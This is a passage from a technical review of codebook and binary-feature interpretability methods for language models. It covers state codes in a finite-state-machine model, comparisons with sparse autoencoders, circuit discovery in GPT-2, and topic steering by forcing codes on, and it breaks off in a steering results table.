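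The largest model tested has 410 million parameters, which is small by current standards. With attention codebooks and $k = 8$, perplexity rose by 9% in the one-layer model and 39% in the 24-layer one. The two models also differ in their data, so these results aren't enough to predict how much perplexity would rise in larger models. No other group appears to have published a replication of the perplexity or speed results.

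Tamkin and colleagues also tested predictions only on the kind of text used for fine-tuning. Pythia's original training text was much broader, and a model fine-tuned on Wikipedia through a bottleneck might lose more of its ability with other text, such as computer code, than one fine-tuned without it. They also did not test tasks such as answering questions or following a long argument. A few wrong tokens can ruin an answer, so performance on these tasks could fall more than a modest drop in average accuracy suggests. The sample texts they print are largely grammatical but factually unreliable with or without codebooks, so they are little help in judging whether this happens.

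## What the codes of a trained model stand for

Nobody knows in advance which features a model should learn from ordinary text, so it is hard to tell a correct interpretation of a code from one that is merely plausible. Tamkin and colleagues therefore began with *TokFSM*, a set of digit sequences generated by a finite-state machine, because they knew its features completely.

### A machine with 100 states

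The machine's states are numbered 00 to 99, and Tamkin and colleagues chose each state's ten possible successors at random. They made every digit a token, so the states 18, 00, 39 become the tokens 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9. Each sequence is 128 digits long.

To predict the next digit, a model has to combine digits into states, learn which ten states can follow each state, and turn the answer back into digits. The four-layer model that learned this has a residual stream only 128 numbers wide.

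Even a perfect model would often guess wrong. The first digit of the next state is the harder one, and the best possible guess is right about 26% of the time. Once that digit is known, few successors remain, and the best guess for the second digit is right about 69% of the time. This makes roughly 47% overall, and the model without codebooks comes close to it:

| Codebooks on | $k$ | Codes per codebook | Next-token accuracy | Valid moves |
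|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | | 46.4% | 96.8% |
| Attention heads | 1 | 2,000 | 46.3% | 96.4% |
| Heads and MLP blocks | 1 | 10,000 | 45.3% | 63.7% |
| Heads and MLP blocks | 4 | 2,000 | 46.0% | 76.3% |
| Heads and MLP blocks | 16 | 20,000 | 46.3% | 91.5% |
| Heads and MLP blocks | 128 | 20,000 | 46.4% | 95.8% |

The share of valid moves in generated sequences shows damage that next-token accuracy misses. Accuracy depends only on the model's top guess, which can be right even if the model also gives a lot of probability to digits that can't occur.

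Tamkin and colleagues chose the third model in the table to interpret. At $k = 1$, each head or MLP block outputs a single code, which makes this version the easiest to study. It is also the worst at the task. More than a third of its moves break the machine's rules, so its codes come from a model that has lost much of the original's skill. At $k = 128$, the model nearly matches the original, but each MLP block has as many active codes as its output has dimensions, and they report no comparable analysis of that version.

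### Codes for states

In the second, third and fourth MLP blocks, Tamkin and colleagues found two families of codes that match the state machine. A state code is on at the second digit of one particular state. For example, code 2543 in the third block is on at the 0 of state 40, as in 50-40-59, but not at the 0 of state 50. A state-plus-digit code is on at a state's first digit when that digit follows one particular state, such as a 5 right after 40.

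The 100 states and the 686 combinations of a state and the next digit make 786 features. The output of an MLP block has only 128 numbers, too few for each feature to have its own. Tamkin and colleagues write on the Stanford AI Lab blog that with codebooks, almost every state got a separate code.

Tamkin and colleagues tested this by using each state code as a detector for its state. Precision is the share of the detector's activations that are correct, and recall is the share of the state's occurrences that it detects. Neurons have graded values, so they set a threshold for each neuron that gave it the same recall as the code, then picked the neuron with the highest precision. The codes averaged 97.1% precision, and the best neurons averaged 70.5%. At these precisions, if a state occurred 1,000 times and both detectors caught 950 of them, the code would also activate wrongly about 28 times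 and the neuron about 400 times.

This is the more convincing of the two comparisons with neurons because the states were fixed before anyone looked at the codes. Replacing the active state codes with those of another state also shifts the model's predictions to that state, so the codes affect the predictions as well as correlating with the states.

However, single neurons are a weak baseline. If the model represents states in superposition, each state should have its own direction in the activations, and a detector trained to find that direction might do as well as a code. It is also unclear what Tamkin and colleagues counted as a neuron. They report 128 per MLP block, which is the width of the block's output. A standard block of this size has 512 neurons between its two matrices. If they tested the output's coordinates, the comparison favoured the codes even more, because those coordinates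 have no special status.

### Why later layers merge states

A code is pure if it is on for only one state, or for only one combination of a state and the next digit. Tamkin and colleagues found very high purity in the first layer where codes can represent states, and lower purity in later layers, where several states often share a code. States that share a code tend to have much more similar next-token probabilities than randomly chosen states. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the later layers shift from identifying the state to predicting what comes next.

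The structure of the machine makes this plausible. Suppose 59 is the only successor beginning with 5 for both state 40 and state 12. After 40-5 or 12-5, the next digit must be 9, and everything later depends only on state 59, so one code can cover both combinations without losing useful information. The last MLP block can merge even more, because its output goes directly into the scores for the next token. In that block, 40-5 could share a code with every other combination that must be followed by a 9.

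For a randomly built machine like this one, roughly 400 of the 686 combinations should allow only one next digit, so they require just ten different predictions. Counting the remaining combinations and the 100 states in the same way gives about 200 distinct predictions in total. The last MLP block has 247 active codes, far fewer than the 786 features but enough for these predictions. The block doesn't make the prediction alone, so the close match may be partly luck.

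Transformers without codebooks also seem to merge distinct situations. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) studied a model trained on a random process with 36 distinct situations, many of which call for the same next-token prediction. The arrangement of these situations could not be recovered from the final residual stream, but it could from the activations of all layers together. Merging may therefore be a normal part of prediction, and a larger codebook wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

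The purity test can miss some mixed codes. Code 2527 in the second MLP block is on at a 9 whenever the two digits before it are 4 and 8. This 9 can be the end of state 89 after state 04, or the start of state 90 after state 48. The pattern is easy to describe, but the two cases are unrelated in the machine. The test used only the first two or three digits of a sequence, where 4, 8, 9 can occur in only one way, so it would count this code as pure.

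Other codes are easy to describe but have no obvious use. Several attention heads have codes that are on for all states beginning with the same digit, such as 51, 52 and 53, although these states are unrelated. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that such a code could be an intermediate step towards identifying the state, or a leftover with no function. The first explanation fits the task, since a head must bring the first digit to the position of the second before a later block can combine them. Tamkin and colleagues also found codes they could not interpret, even in this simple world.

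### Codes in natural language

For language, Tamkin and colleagues interpreted the models with codebooks on the attention heads and $k = 8$. These are some of the codes they list, with fragments of text where each code is on:

| Model | Interpretation | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, layer 2 | Names beginning with B | Boulting, Bockscar |
| Wikipedia, layer 5 | Years from 2000 onwards | "As of 2011", "In 2014" |
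| Wikipedia, layer 8 | Months after a preposition | "in August", "On September 1" |
| Wikipedia, layer 10 | Units of area | "square miles", "square metres" |
| *TinyStories* | Negative emotions | scared, nervous, fearful |
| *TinyStories* | Fighting | "quarrel loudly", "fighting over the thread" |

The codes cover spelling, grammar and meaning. Some are narrower than a person might expect. For example, the code for months depends on the preposition as well as the month.

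The fighting code is often active on a token near the relevant word instead of on the word itself. In "fighting over the thread" it is active on "the", and in another story about a fight over a toy it is active on "over". Similarly, a code for finding things is active on "the" in a sentence about two children who found a ball in the hut. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the network stores information at nearby tokens and retrieves it through attention when needed.

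A simpler explanation applies to the one-layer *TinyStories* model. A head's output at "the" combines information from "the" and earlier tokens, including "fighting". Information that the sentence is about a fight helps the model predict the next word. The code therefore describes what the head adds at that position, which may differ from the meaning of the word there. Someone who looks only at the words where a code is on could easily conclude that the code has no pattern.

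### The regular-expression test

Tamkin and colleagues also compared codes with neurons in the Wikipedia model. They wrote a regular expression, a text search pattern, for each of a set of codes that seemed to have simple meanings. For a code that is on at years beginning with 2, the pattern was a 2 followed by three digits. They counted a code as correct wherever its pattern matched, and again compared it with the neuron that had the highest precision at the same recall. The codes' average precision was over 30% higher than the neurons'.

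The patterns are approximate. The year pattern also matches the number 2500, and the country pattern leaves out some countries and spellings. Tamkin and colleagues think such errors probably make both codes and neurons look less precise than they are.

A more serious problem is that the researchers wrote the patterns to fit codes they had already found interpretable. They acknowledge that this could slightly favour the codes, but argue that searching every neuron in the network for the best match reduces the bias. The search does give neurons many chances to match each pattern, but the researchers wrote no patterns for neurons that had equally clear meanings of their own. Starting from interpretable neurons and searching for the best code might have reversed the result.

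The number of candidates also matters. Tamkin and colleagues write that they searched 410 million neurons, but 410 million is the model's parameter count. A transformer of this shape has about 98,000 neurons in its MLP blocks, compared with 3.84 million codes. With so many codes, some would probably match simple patterns well even if most had no clear meaning. A fairer test would fix a list of features in advance and find the best code and the best neuron for each, as the *TokFSM* test did with states.

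### Codes without a clear meaning

Tamkin and colleagues report that most codes in their single-layer models had a comprehensible interpretation, but many in the larger models did not. They don't know whether more effort would reveal what the unexplained codes mean or whether those codes have no single meaning.

One possible cause is that a single code represents several features, as happens when states merge in the *TokFSM* model. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that larger codebooks, or a $k$ that varies with the input, might help, but they are unsure whether either would solve the problem.

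Several codes can also represent one feature together. In a hypothetical example from Tamkin and colleagues, codes 1 and 2 together mean happiness, while codes 1 and 3 together mean cars. Code 1 would then seem meaningless because its examples would mix happy passages with passages about cars. They consider complicated combinations unlikely because the layer selects codes only by their similarity to the activation. This limits the layer, but simple combinations remain easy to select, since an activation between two codes can select both. Tamkin and colleagues suggest checking which codes tend to be on together.

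Because $k$ is fixed, a code can also be on where it matches the activation poorly, and a random sample of its passages will include these poor matches. Sorting the passages by the activation's similarity to the code might reveal a pattern that is hard to see in a random sample.

The *TokFSM* model has a $k$ of 1, so each codebook selects only the closest code. This avoids both combinations of codes within a codebook and poorly matching eighth choices. That may be one reason its codes are so much clearer than those of the Wikipedia model, and its far simpler data may be another.

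### Codebooks in a game-playing agent

The strongest published evidence against readable codes comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited* (Eaton, Balloch and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent called IRIS that plays *Crafter*, a survival game similar to *Minecraft*. IRIS turns each game image into codes from a codebook of 512, predicts the next codes with a transformer, and turns codes back into images with a decoder.

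After training the agent, Eaton and colleagues recorded 127,434 steps of play over 714 episodes. For every code selected in each image, they used Grad-CAM, which produces a heatmap estimating which parts of an image matter most to part of a network. They then cut out the regions where the heatmap was strongest. If a code stood for water, its cut-outs should mostly have shown water.

To measure this, they passed the cut-outs through ResNet50, a network trained to classify photographs, and compared the resulting vectors. They counted a code as consistent if the vectors for its cut-outs were similar to their average. For most codes, the similarity was barely higher than for randomly chosen cut-outs. Only "a handful" were consistent, including codes for grass, water, stone and the numbers in the player's inventory, and even these had exceptions.

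Eaton and colleagues also looked for pairs of codes that might represent something together. When either of the two most strongly linked pairs occurred, each code's cut-outs were extremely consistent. But each pair appeared in only about 0.1% of the images, and all the examples of one pair came from a single episode, in which neighbouring images look alike anyway.

The paper attributes this result to how the model learns. Training rewards the model for reconstructing the whole image from all the codes together, and each encoder vector can contain information from the entire image, so nothing pushes the model to keep one object in one code.

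A bachelor's thesis by Lu (2025), *On Learning Representations in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gives similar evidence for IRIS playing Atari games. Lu found that one code tended to affect several places in the image, and that other codes could change its effect. Representing a change in an object's attribute, such as its position, usually took several codes together.

Two weaknesses in Eaton and colleagues' measurements could make the codes look worse than they are. The researchers dropped the roughly 90% of heatmaps that were entirely zero, so the results cover only about a tenth of the selections. ResNet50 was trained on photographs and may not distinguish small pieces of a blocky game image well. But the researchers also looked at the cut-outs themselves, and found no clear theme for most codes there either.

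IRIS's codes have to describe a whole image, while a codebook on an attention head describes only what that head adds, so it is risky to apply the IRIS result directly to language models. The result does show that replacing vectors with codes isn't enough by itself to make them readable. Eaton and colleagues also examined 477 of the 512 codes, including many that looked meaningless, whereas the examples from language models were mostly selected because they made sense.

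### What share of the codes is interpretable

Nobody appears to have measured what share of a codebook transformer's codes are interpretable. Tamkin and colleagues say that "most" codes are interpretable in single-layer models and that larger models have "many" uninterpretable ones, without giving a percentage. The ten example codes they print for the two language models show that some codes are interpretable, but those from the Wikipedia model come from a list of 3.84 million.

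The closest measurements are for codes fitted to the activations of existing language models. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* measured the label purity of such codes on text-classification tasks. A code's purity is the share of its tokens that come from texts with the code's most common label. On tasks with two labels, such as positive and negative film reviews, average purity was between 60% and 76%, compared with 50% for random assignment. The word "entertainment" was assigned one code in a negative review and another in a positive one, and these codes had purities of 91% and 97%.

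Label purity doesn't measure whether a code has a clear meaning. A code for months could be easy to interpret and still have a purity of about 0.50, because months appear in positive and negative reviews alike. A code could also reach a purity of 1.0 by covering unrelated words from negative reviews.

The same paper tested whether people could use the codes. Fourteen annotators looked at word clouds for 19 film-review sentences. Each cloud showed the words that shared a code with the sentence's most important word. Without seeing the sentence, the annotators guessed whether the model had called the review positive or negative. They were right 78% of the time, compared with 54% for word clouds from an older clustering method. This is a clear improvement, but the annotators only had to recognize whether the words were positive or negative, and they saw very few codes.

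*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) fitted about 400 codes to the last layer of several frozen models. On news articles, one code grouped baseball players such as Jeter and Ramirez, another grouped football clubs such as Arsenal and Chelsea, and a third grouped words about drugs and cancer treatment. Three language models then ranked the codes against groups from two clustering methods, using 50 texts for each of 12 combinations of model and dataset. The codes had the best average rank in eight of the 12. But a ranking doesn't show how many codes are interpretable, because the best-ranked explanation may still be poor.

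Researchers could probably measure directly what share of codes have good explanations. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) used language models to explain features, including ones that are only on or off, and to score the explanations. Researchers could apply the same method to a random sample of codes from the models that Tamkin and colleagues released. If the scores were reliable, about 400 codes would be enough to estimate the share to within five percentage points.

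The share of codes found to be interpretable would depend on how the codes were sampled. Sampling all codes with equal probability would give the interpretable share of the codebook, most of which is rarely used. Sampling codes in proportion to how often they are active would give the interpretable share of a typical token's active codes. The two shares could be very different, because a small number of codes account for a large part of all selections. The second matters more to someone trying to read the 3,072 codes that are active for one token in the Wikipedia model.

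## On-or-off codes compared with graded features

Codes are either on or off, whereas the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) vary in strength. Tamkin and colleagues trace this difference to whether features are thought of as points, which are either present or absent, or as directions. How far an activation extends along a direction carries meaning, so one direction can represent both a mildly negative film review and a scathing one.

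### The case for points

The strength of a graded feature is hard to interpret. A strength of 0.52 could represent a roughly even chance that the feature is present, or near certainty that it is present to a moderate degree. A single direction can also hold several features. In an example from Tamkin and colleagues, a later layer takes the softmax of $x$, $2x - 1$ and $5x - 7$, where $x$ is the strength. The first term is largest when $x$ is below 1, the second when $x$ is between 1 and 2, and the third when $x$ is above 2. The network can therefore store three alternatives in what looks like one feature.

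Graded features can also carry information unnoticed in their weak activations, which researchers call smuggling. Some SAEs are trained with a penalty on the sum of their activations, which favours a few strong features but can leave many others slightly above zero. People usually interpret a feature from the passages where it is strongest, so they would miss whatever the weak activations carry. Codebook codes have no weak activations, because each code is either on or off and contributes nothing when it is off.

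Top-k SAEs keep only the $k$ strongest features and set the rest to zero, which also prevents the zeroed features from carrying hidden information. But the exact strengths of the kept features can still carry a lot of information. Choosing 8 codes out of 10,000 conveys at most 91 bits, and giving each chosen code a 16-bit strength could add up to 128 more.

### Objections and replies

Many things that a language model has to represent, such as sentiment, come in degrees, but a code is either on or off. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that a model could represent degrees by turning on several codes at once, using codes at nearby tokens, or having different codes for different levels.

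The earlier codebook with the codes (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (−1, 0) shows how the last option could work. Suppose $k = 1$ and the activation is $(s, 1)$, where $s \ge 0$ is the strength of some feature. The layer selects (0, 1) while $s$ is below about 0.41, (1, 1) up to about 2.41, and (1, 0) beyond that. This works only because changing $s$ changes the activation's direction. Someone interpreting the codes would also have to discover that these three form a scale.

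Tamkin and colleagues add that codebook models predict text well even though their codes can't vary in strength. This reply is only partly convincing, since perplexity on Wikipedia rose by 39% with attention codebooks and $k = 8$. Some of that increase may come from the lack of graded strengths, but their experiments don't isolate that effect.

The other objections are that one code may represent several features, and that one feature may need several codes. The merged states in the *TokFSM* model show that the first problem does occur. Tamkin and colleagues point out that directions can have both problems too. The objections therefore favour directions only if the problems are worse for codes, which an experiment can measure.

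### Removing the strengths from a sparse autoencoder

*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* compares sparse coders with and without strengths. The binary version adds one step to a top-k SAE:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{Binarise}\big[\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})\big] + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Binarise turns every positive number into 1 and everything else into 0. If the encoder outputs (3.1, 0.2, 1.4, −0.5) and $k = 2$, an ordinary SAE produces (3.1, 0, 1.4, 0) and the binary one produces (1, 0, 1, 0). The decoder then adds up the selected directions without scaling them, as a codebook layer does. The backward pass uses the slope of a sigmoid in place of the slope of the step. Unlike a codebook layer, the binary SAE has separate encoder and decoder weights and leaves the language model frozen.

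Most of the experiments use skip-transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input. The skip version adds a linear function of the input to the prediction, so some continuous information bypasses the features even when they are binary.

The researchers trained coders for SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, on 10 billion tokens with several values of $k$. To score a feature, they had the language model Llama 3.1 write an explanation of it from 40 passages. Llama then used the explanation to judge 100 other passages, half of which contained the active feature. The detection task was to judge whether the feature was active anywhere in the passage, and the fuzzing task was to judge whether it was active on a highlighted token. The score is F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

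When every feature counted equally, binary transcoders matched or beat graded ones on the fuzzing task in every layer and at every $k$. However, replacing the real MLP output with a binary transcoder's output raised the language model's loss more than replacing it with a graded transcoder's output.

Binary transcoders also had more features that were active very often and had no clear meaning. In one layer, the most frequent binary feature was active on over half of all tokens, while no graded feature was active on more than 10%. Such features hardly affect an ordinary average score, so the researchers also weighted each feature's score by how often it was active. A feature that is active on half of all tokens then counts as much as 500 features that are each active on one token in 1,000. With this weighting, graded transcoders scored slightly higher.

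The researchers suspect that information once held in weak activations moved into the very frequent features. If so, removing the strengths only relocates the uninterpretable part. Another possibility is that binary features are poorly suited to making small corrections. A graded feature can contribute a little, but an active binary one contributes its full vector, so the coder may need some general-purpose features to compensate.

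The reversal is also inconsistent. In a single run on a larger, 1.7-billion-parameter model, binary features scored higher with and without weighting. Their weighted fuzzing score was 0.80, against 0.66 for graded features. On the small model, the researchers scored only 100 features per layer, so a few very frequent ones could have strongly affected the weighted average.

The same paper includes a sparse probing test, which measures how well a classifier can recognize concepts from only a few features. Fine-tuning here means training the transcoders further to preserve the language model's predictions.

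| Sparse-probing score | Graded | Binary | Graded, fine-tuned | Binary, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 69.1 | 64.0 |
| Layer 9 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 60.4 | 67.8 |
| Layer 18 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| Layer 27 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 74.5 | 77.3 |

According to the paper's text, binary transcoders are worse before fine-tuning and better after it, but in these figures they are better in three of the four layers both times. Binary features may therefore separate concepts well even though they reconstruct activations less accurately.

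Two examples from the paper show how far to trust the interpretability scores. One graded feature was active in Python code documentation at the top seven of its ten strength levels, but in unrelated text at the bottom three. Binary features are meant to solve this problem. A binary feature for searching had perfect scores, but it was off for some uses of "search". The scoring missed this because the passages without the feature were chosen at random and seldom mentioned searching.

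The researchers suggest mixing binary and graded features, and do not recommend binary coders for most purposes. Their evidence doesn't transfer directly to codebook transformers, whose weights can adapt to the codes.

### A penalty on frequent features

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, tried to prevent very frequent features during training. Their autoencoder turns a feature on whenever its input is zero or above, so the number of active features can vary. Besides the reconstruction error, the loss penalizes features that tend to switch on and off together, and adds an entropy term computed over a batch of 512 activations:

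$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the batch in which feature $i$ is on. A feature that is on 1% of the time adds 0.07 to $H$, and one that is on 37% of the time adds 0.53, the maximum. A feature that is on 99% of the time adds only 0.01, so the penalty doesn't discourage features that are almost always on. When Cho and colleagues interpret the features, they measure how far each one departs from its average, so a feature that is nearly always on stands out when it is off.

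The method was compared with several kinds of SAE on two small Llama models. The score is the share of new examples that a language model judged to fit the feature's explanation.

| Layer | Top-k SAE: active features | Top-k SAE: score | Binary: active features | Binary: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B model, layer 5 | 3,531 | 0.44 | 3,012 | 0.42 |
| 1B model, layer 9 | 3,179 | 0.45 | 4,675 | 0.37 |
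| 1B model, layer 11 | 3,417 | 0.44 | 5,464 | 0.36 |
| 1B model, layer 14 | 2,702 | 0.39 | 6,120 | 0.32 |
| 3B model, layer 20 | 3,234 | 0.40 | 9,308 | 0.31 |

The binary autoencoder found more features in four of the five layers but had a lower average score in all five. This is the opposite of the unweighted result for binary transcoders. Cho and colleagues attribute the low scores to complex features that are hard to put into words. They report that the binary autoencoder does best once they remove some of the low-scoring features, but this is weak evidence because removing the worst features would raise any method's average.

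They suggest that the binary autoencoder finds so many features partly because it splits continuous properties, such as colour, into several on-or-off ones. Results from a variant that combines several bits into one graded feature before decoding support this idea. Two bits give four strengths: 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. In layer 11, the variant had 30% lower reconstruction error than purely binary features and fewer active features (4,195 instead of 5,464), while the average score rose slightly, from 0.36 to 0.37. Some properties thus seem to need a few levels, though far fewer than an ordinary SAE allows. The variant also has more bits in total, which explains part of the lower error.

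### Grouping a frozen model's activations

A VQ-VAE trained on the activations of a frozen language model replaces each activation with a single code. Researchers can then treat all tokens that share a code as one concept.

*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* uses activations from one layer to predict those four layers higher, through a codebook that usually has 400 codes. During training, the method picks at random among the five nearest codes, favouring closer ones, to keep more codes in use. Enlarging the codebook soon brings little benefit. Tripling it to 1,200 codes raised the effective code count only from 139 to 185.

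The decoder also receives the encoder's unquantized outputs. The researchers intend this so that the codes don't have to carry low-level detail, but it also lets the decoder make predictions using information that the codes lack. Advocates of on-or-off codes want to prevent this kind of bypass.

To test whether the codes matter, the researchers found the word that contributed most to a model's classification of a text. They then removed the direction of that word's code from the vector representing the whole text and measured how accurately a separate classifier could still predict the label. This method reduced accuracy the most in five of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Clustering reduced it the most in three, a VQ-VAE for a single layer in two, and two kinds of SAE in one each.

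The effect of removing the direction varied widely. On film reviews with the model RoBERTa, accuracy fell to 6%, while on news articles with Llama-2-7B it fell by less than 2%. A classifier with no information about a two-way label would still be right about half the time, so in the RoBERTa case the removal must have reversed most of the answers, which is more than erasing a concept.

Yu and colleagues use a simpler design for a single layer, in which the decoder receives only the code. Its main advantage is computational efficiency. It processed 500,000 activations in about 9 minutes with 2.5 GB of memory, while k-means took 7 minutes but used 17.5 GB. Hierarchical clustering, which compares every pair of activations, took 3.5 hours for 100,000 activations and failed when given more than 200,000.

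In six of nine main comparisons, removing a code's direction changed the model's confidence more than removing the directions found by the two clustering methods. Yu and colleagues also compared their codes with the strongest feature of an existing SAE. On film reviews, removing the code's direction changed confidence by 0.30, compared with 0.06 for the SAE feature. But an SAE describes an activation with many features, so testing only the strongest puts the SAE at a disadvantage.

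### Finding the parts of a model that do a task

Codes can also help locate a computation. Given the text "John and Mary went to a shop, and Mary gave a drink to", a model should predict "John". This task is a good test because researchers had already worked out by hand which attention heads perform it in GPT-2 small, an early language model.

The blog post *Can quantised autoencoders find and interpret circuits in language models?* describes a VQ-VAE trained on GPT-2's residual stream for 500 such sentences and 500 random passages. The VQ-VAE gave each sentence one code at each of 13 points in the model. A two-level decision tree using these codes told the two kinds of text apart 93% of the time, and a deeper tree that treated each code as a separate category reached 100%. However, the most informative code indicated only that a name comes next.

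The author then made the task harder by using similar sentences with a third name in place of the repeated one. This time there were only 32 codes, and they described the separate outputs of attention layers and MLP blocks. Accuracy was 89%, and the most useful code was in attention layer 8. To check this in GPT-2 itself, the author copied each attention layer's output from a normal sentence into an altered one. Copying layer 8's output did the most to restore the correct answer.

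The author worked backwards from one informative code to the codes that predicted it and arrived at six attention layers, all of which contain heads from the known circuit. The author estimates the probability of this happening by chance at 0.02%, assuming that 8 of 24 layers contain such heads. But 12 of those layers are MLP blocks, which have no heads. If the six layers were chosen from only the 12 attention layers, the probability would be 3%. Readers of the post also objected that it didn't compare the method with simpler ones, and that the test sentences were too similar to the training sentences.

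O'Neill and Bui (2024) made a more systematic comparison in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*. They trained an SAE on the outputs of GPT-2's attention heads, then used the index of each head's strongest feature as its code, ignoring the feature's strength. A head's score is the number of codes that appear only in sentences requiring the task, divided by the number of distinct codes it uses across all sentences. For example, if a head uses codes 3, 7 and 9 for sentences requiring the task and codes 7 and 12 for the others, its score is 2/4.

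On three tasks with known circuits, this method generally matched or outperformed three earlier ones, although one of them was better at finding connections between heads in one task. It took less than 15 seconds and needed only ten training examples. Knowing which feature is strongest thus seems to be enough to find the relevant heads, but it doesn't explain what they compute.

### Measuring how far ahead a model plans

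In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, the codes don't have to mean anything. The researchers train separate VQ-VAEs to compress different sets of activations, such as all those computed for a prompt, into one code each. They then count how often pairs of codes occur together and compute their mutual information:

$$I(A; B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b) \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

This measure is zero if knowing one code doesn't help predict the other, and it grows as one code better predicts the other. Computing it from the raw activations would be impractical because they have too many dimensions. The result depends on how the VQ-VAE compresses the activations, so the researchers compare values only within the same experiment.

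They applied the method to small transformers they had trained themselves. In sentences from an artificial grammar, the prompt's code had the most information about the next token and about a fifth as much about the token ten places after that. When the task was to find a path between two points in a network, the prompt's code had more information about the second intermediate point than about the first. This suggests that the model had begun to work out later steps before writing the first one.

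Each path-finding problem had two correct paths and a decoy, with no intermediate points in common. When the model wrote one of the correct paths, the researchers measured how much information the prompt's code contained about the other. In models trained to predict the next token, the code contained 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct path as about the decoy when paths were short, but only 1.45 times as much when they were long.

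### What fitted and built-in codes can each show

Codes fitted to a frozen model describe the model people use. Researchers can fit them to models too large to retrain, and can choose what each code summarizes. One of these codes can cover a whole prompt, as in the planning study, while a built-in code covers one component's output for one token.

Activations with the same fitted code can differ in ways that affect later layers. The codes also can't simply replace the activations, since Tamkin and colleagues' frozen Wikipedia model became much less accurate when it used codes trained only for reconstruction.

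When a head in a codebook transformer selects the same codes for two inputs, it produces exactly the same output for both. So if it selects the same codes for "he" and "she", its output at that token can't carry the difference between them. A fitted code can't support this conclusion, and neither can an SAE feature that is on for both words but at different strengths.

The conclusion would apply only to the fine-tuned codebook model. Testing whether it also holds for the original model would require an experiment on the original model's activations, like the one that confirmed the role of attention layer 8 in GPT-2.

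## Steering text by switching codes on, compared with adding steering vectors

The passages where a code is on can suggest what it stands for, but they don't show whether the model uses it. Switching the code on where it would normally be off tests whether it does. If the output changes as expected, the same change can also be used to control the model. Researchers call this steering, which means changing a model's output by changing its activations while it runs.

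For example, a code that switches on mostly around "candle", "matches" and "lighters" probably has something to do with fire. To test this, Tamkin and colleagues would force the code on while the model generates text and check whether the text becomes about fire.

### What a forced code does to a layer's output

A codebook layer always adds up $k$ codes, so a forced code has to take the place of another. If the topic code $c_t$ takes $j$ of the $k$ places, the output is

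$$\hat{a} = j\,c_t + \sum_{i \in S_{k-j}} c_i$$

where $S_{k-j}$ contains the $k-j$ codes most similar to the activation. With $j = 1$, the topic code replaces only the weakest of the selected codes. With $j = k$, the layer outputs $k$ copies of the topic code and nothing else.

For the activation (2, 1), the small layer with the codes (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (−1, 0) and $k = 2$ normally selects (1, 1) and (1, 0), which add up to (2, 1). Suppose (−1, 0) is the topic code. With $j = 1$, it replaces (1, 0), the weaker match, and the output moves 2 units to (0, 1). With $j = 2$, it replaces both codes, and the output moves about 4.1 units to (−2, 0). Without steering, this layer can only produce (2, 1), (1, 2), (−1, 1) and (0, 0), so the layers after it would never normally receive either forced output.

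If the layer belongs to an attention head with output projection $W_O$, forcing one copy of the code ($j = 1$) changes the residual stream by

$$h \leftarrow h + W_O c_t - W_O c_{\text{last}}$$

where $c_{\text{last}}$ is the code that lost its place. Forcing a code on thus adds a fixed vector to the stream and removes a small part of what the head would have contributed. A steering vector is also a fixed vector that someone adds to a model's activations, so the two methods have more in common than the language of switches suggests. The main differences are where the vector comes from, what sets its length, and what it displaces.

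### Moving a state machine to another state

The clearest test uses the $k = 1$ version of the *TokFSM* model, which predicts digits from a machine with 100 states, because we know what the output should be after a code is replaced. After the model read a state, such as 40, Tamkin and colleagues replaced that state's code with the code for another, such as 18, and recomputed everything after that point. They then compared the model's next-digit prediction with the one it makes after actually reading 18.

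The measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's prediction and the target, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and was scaled so that making no change scores 1. On average over 500 random swaps, changing the state codes in the MLP blocks moved the prediction most of the way to the new state. Swapping the codes for a state plus the next digit made the prediction almost identical to the target.

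Swapping the code in only one MLP block had a much smaller effect, as did swapping the codes in all the attention heads. Tamkin and colleagues conclude that the model stores this information mainly across several MLP blocks. After a swap in one block, the others still add the old state to the residual stream, so the final scores reflect both the old and new states. Someone testing these codes one block at a time could wrongly conclude that they hardly matter.

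The result is strong evidence that the codes affect the predictions, but it may be possible to get the same result without a codebook. At $k = 1$ a code is the block's entire output, so swapping codes gives the block exactly the output it would have had for the other state. Researchers do much the same with ordinary transformers by copying activations from one input's run into another's, and copying the outputs of several MLP blocks would probably change an ordinary model's predictions too. With a codebook, the researcher can pick the new state from a list instead of finding a suitable input and running the model on it.

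The target in this test is also the model's own prediction for the new state, which may be wrong because this version often makes invalid moves.

### Steering the topic of a text

For natural language, Tamkin and colleagues used the models with codebooks on the attention heads and $k = 8$. A topic usually spans many words, so they looked for codes that were on for more than half of the tokens in some passage. They then read other passages where each of these codes was on and kept the codes that were often on in texts about the same topic. During generation, they forced the chosen codes on at every token, starting with the prompt.

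These are the results for the Wikipedia model, as the share of generated texts that mention the topic:

| Topic | No steering | Topic codes replace the weakest codes | One topic code replaces all eight | Topic codes | Heads containing them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5% | 55.0% | 75.0% | 18 | 4 |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95.0% | 18 | 8 |
| Films | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90.0% | 12 | 5 |
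| Songs | 20.0% | 32.5% | 85.0% | 17 | 11 |

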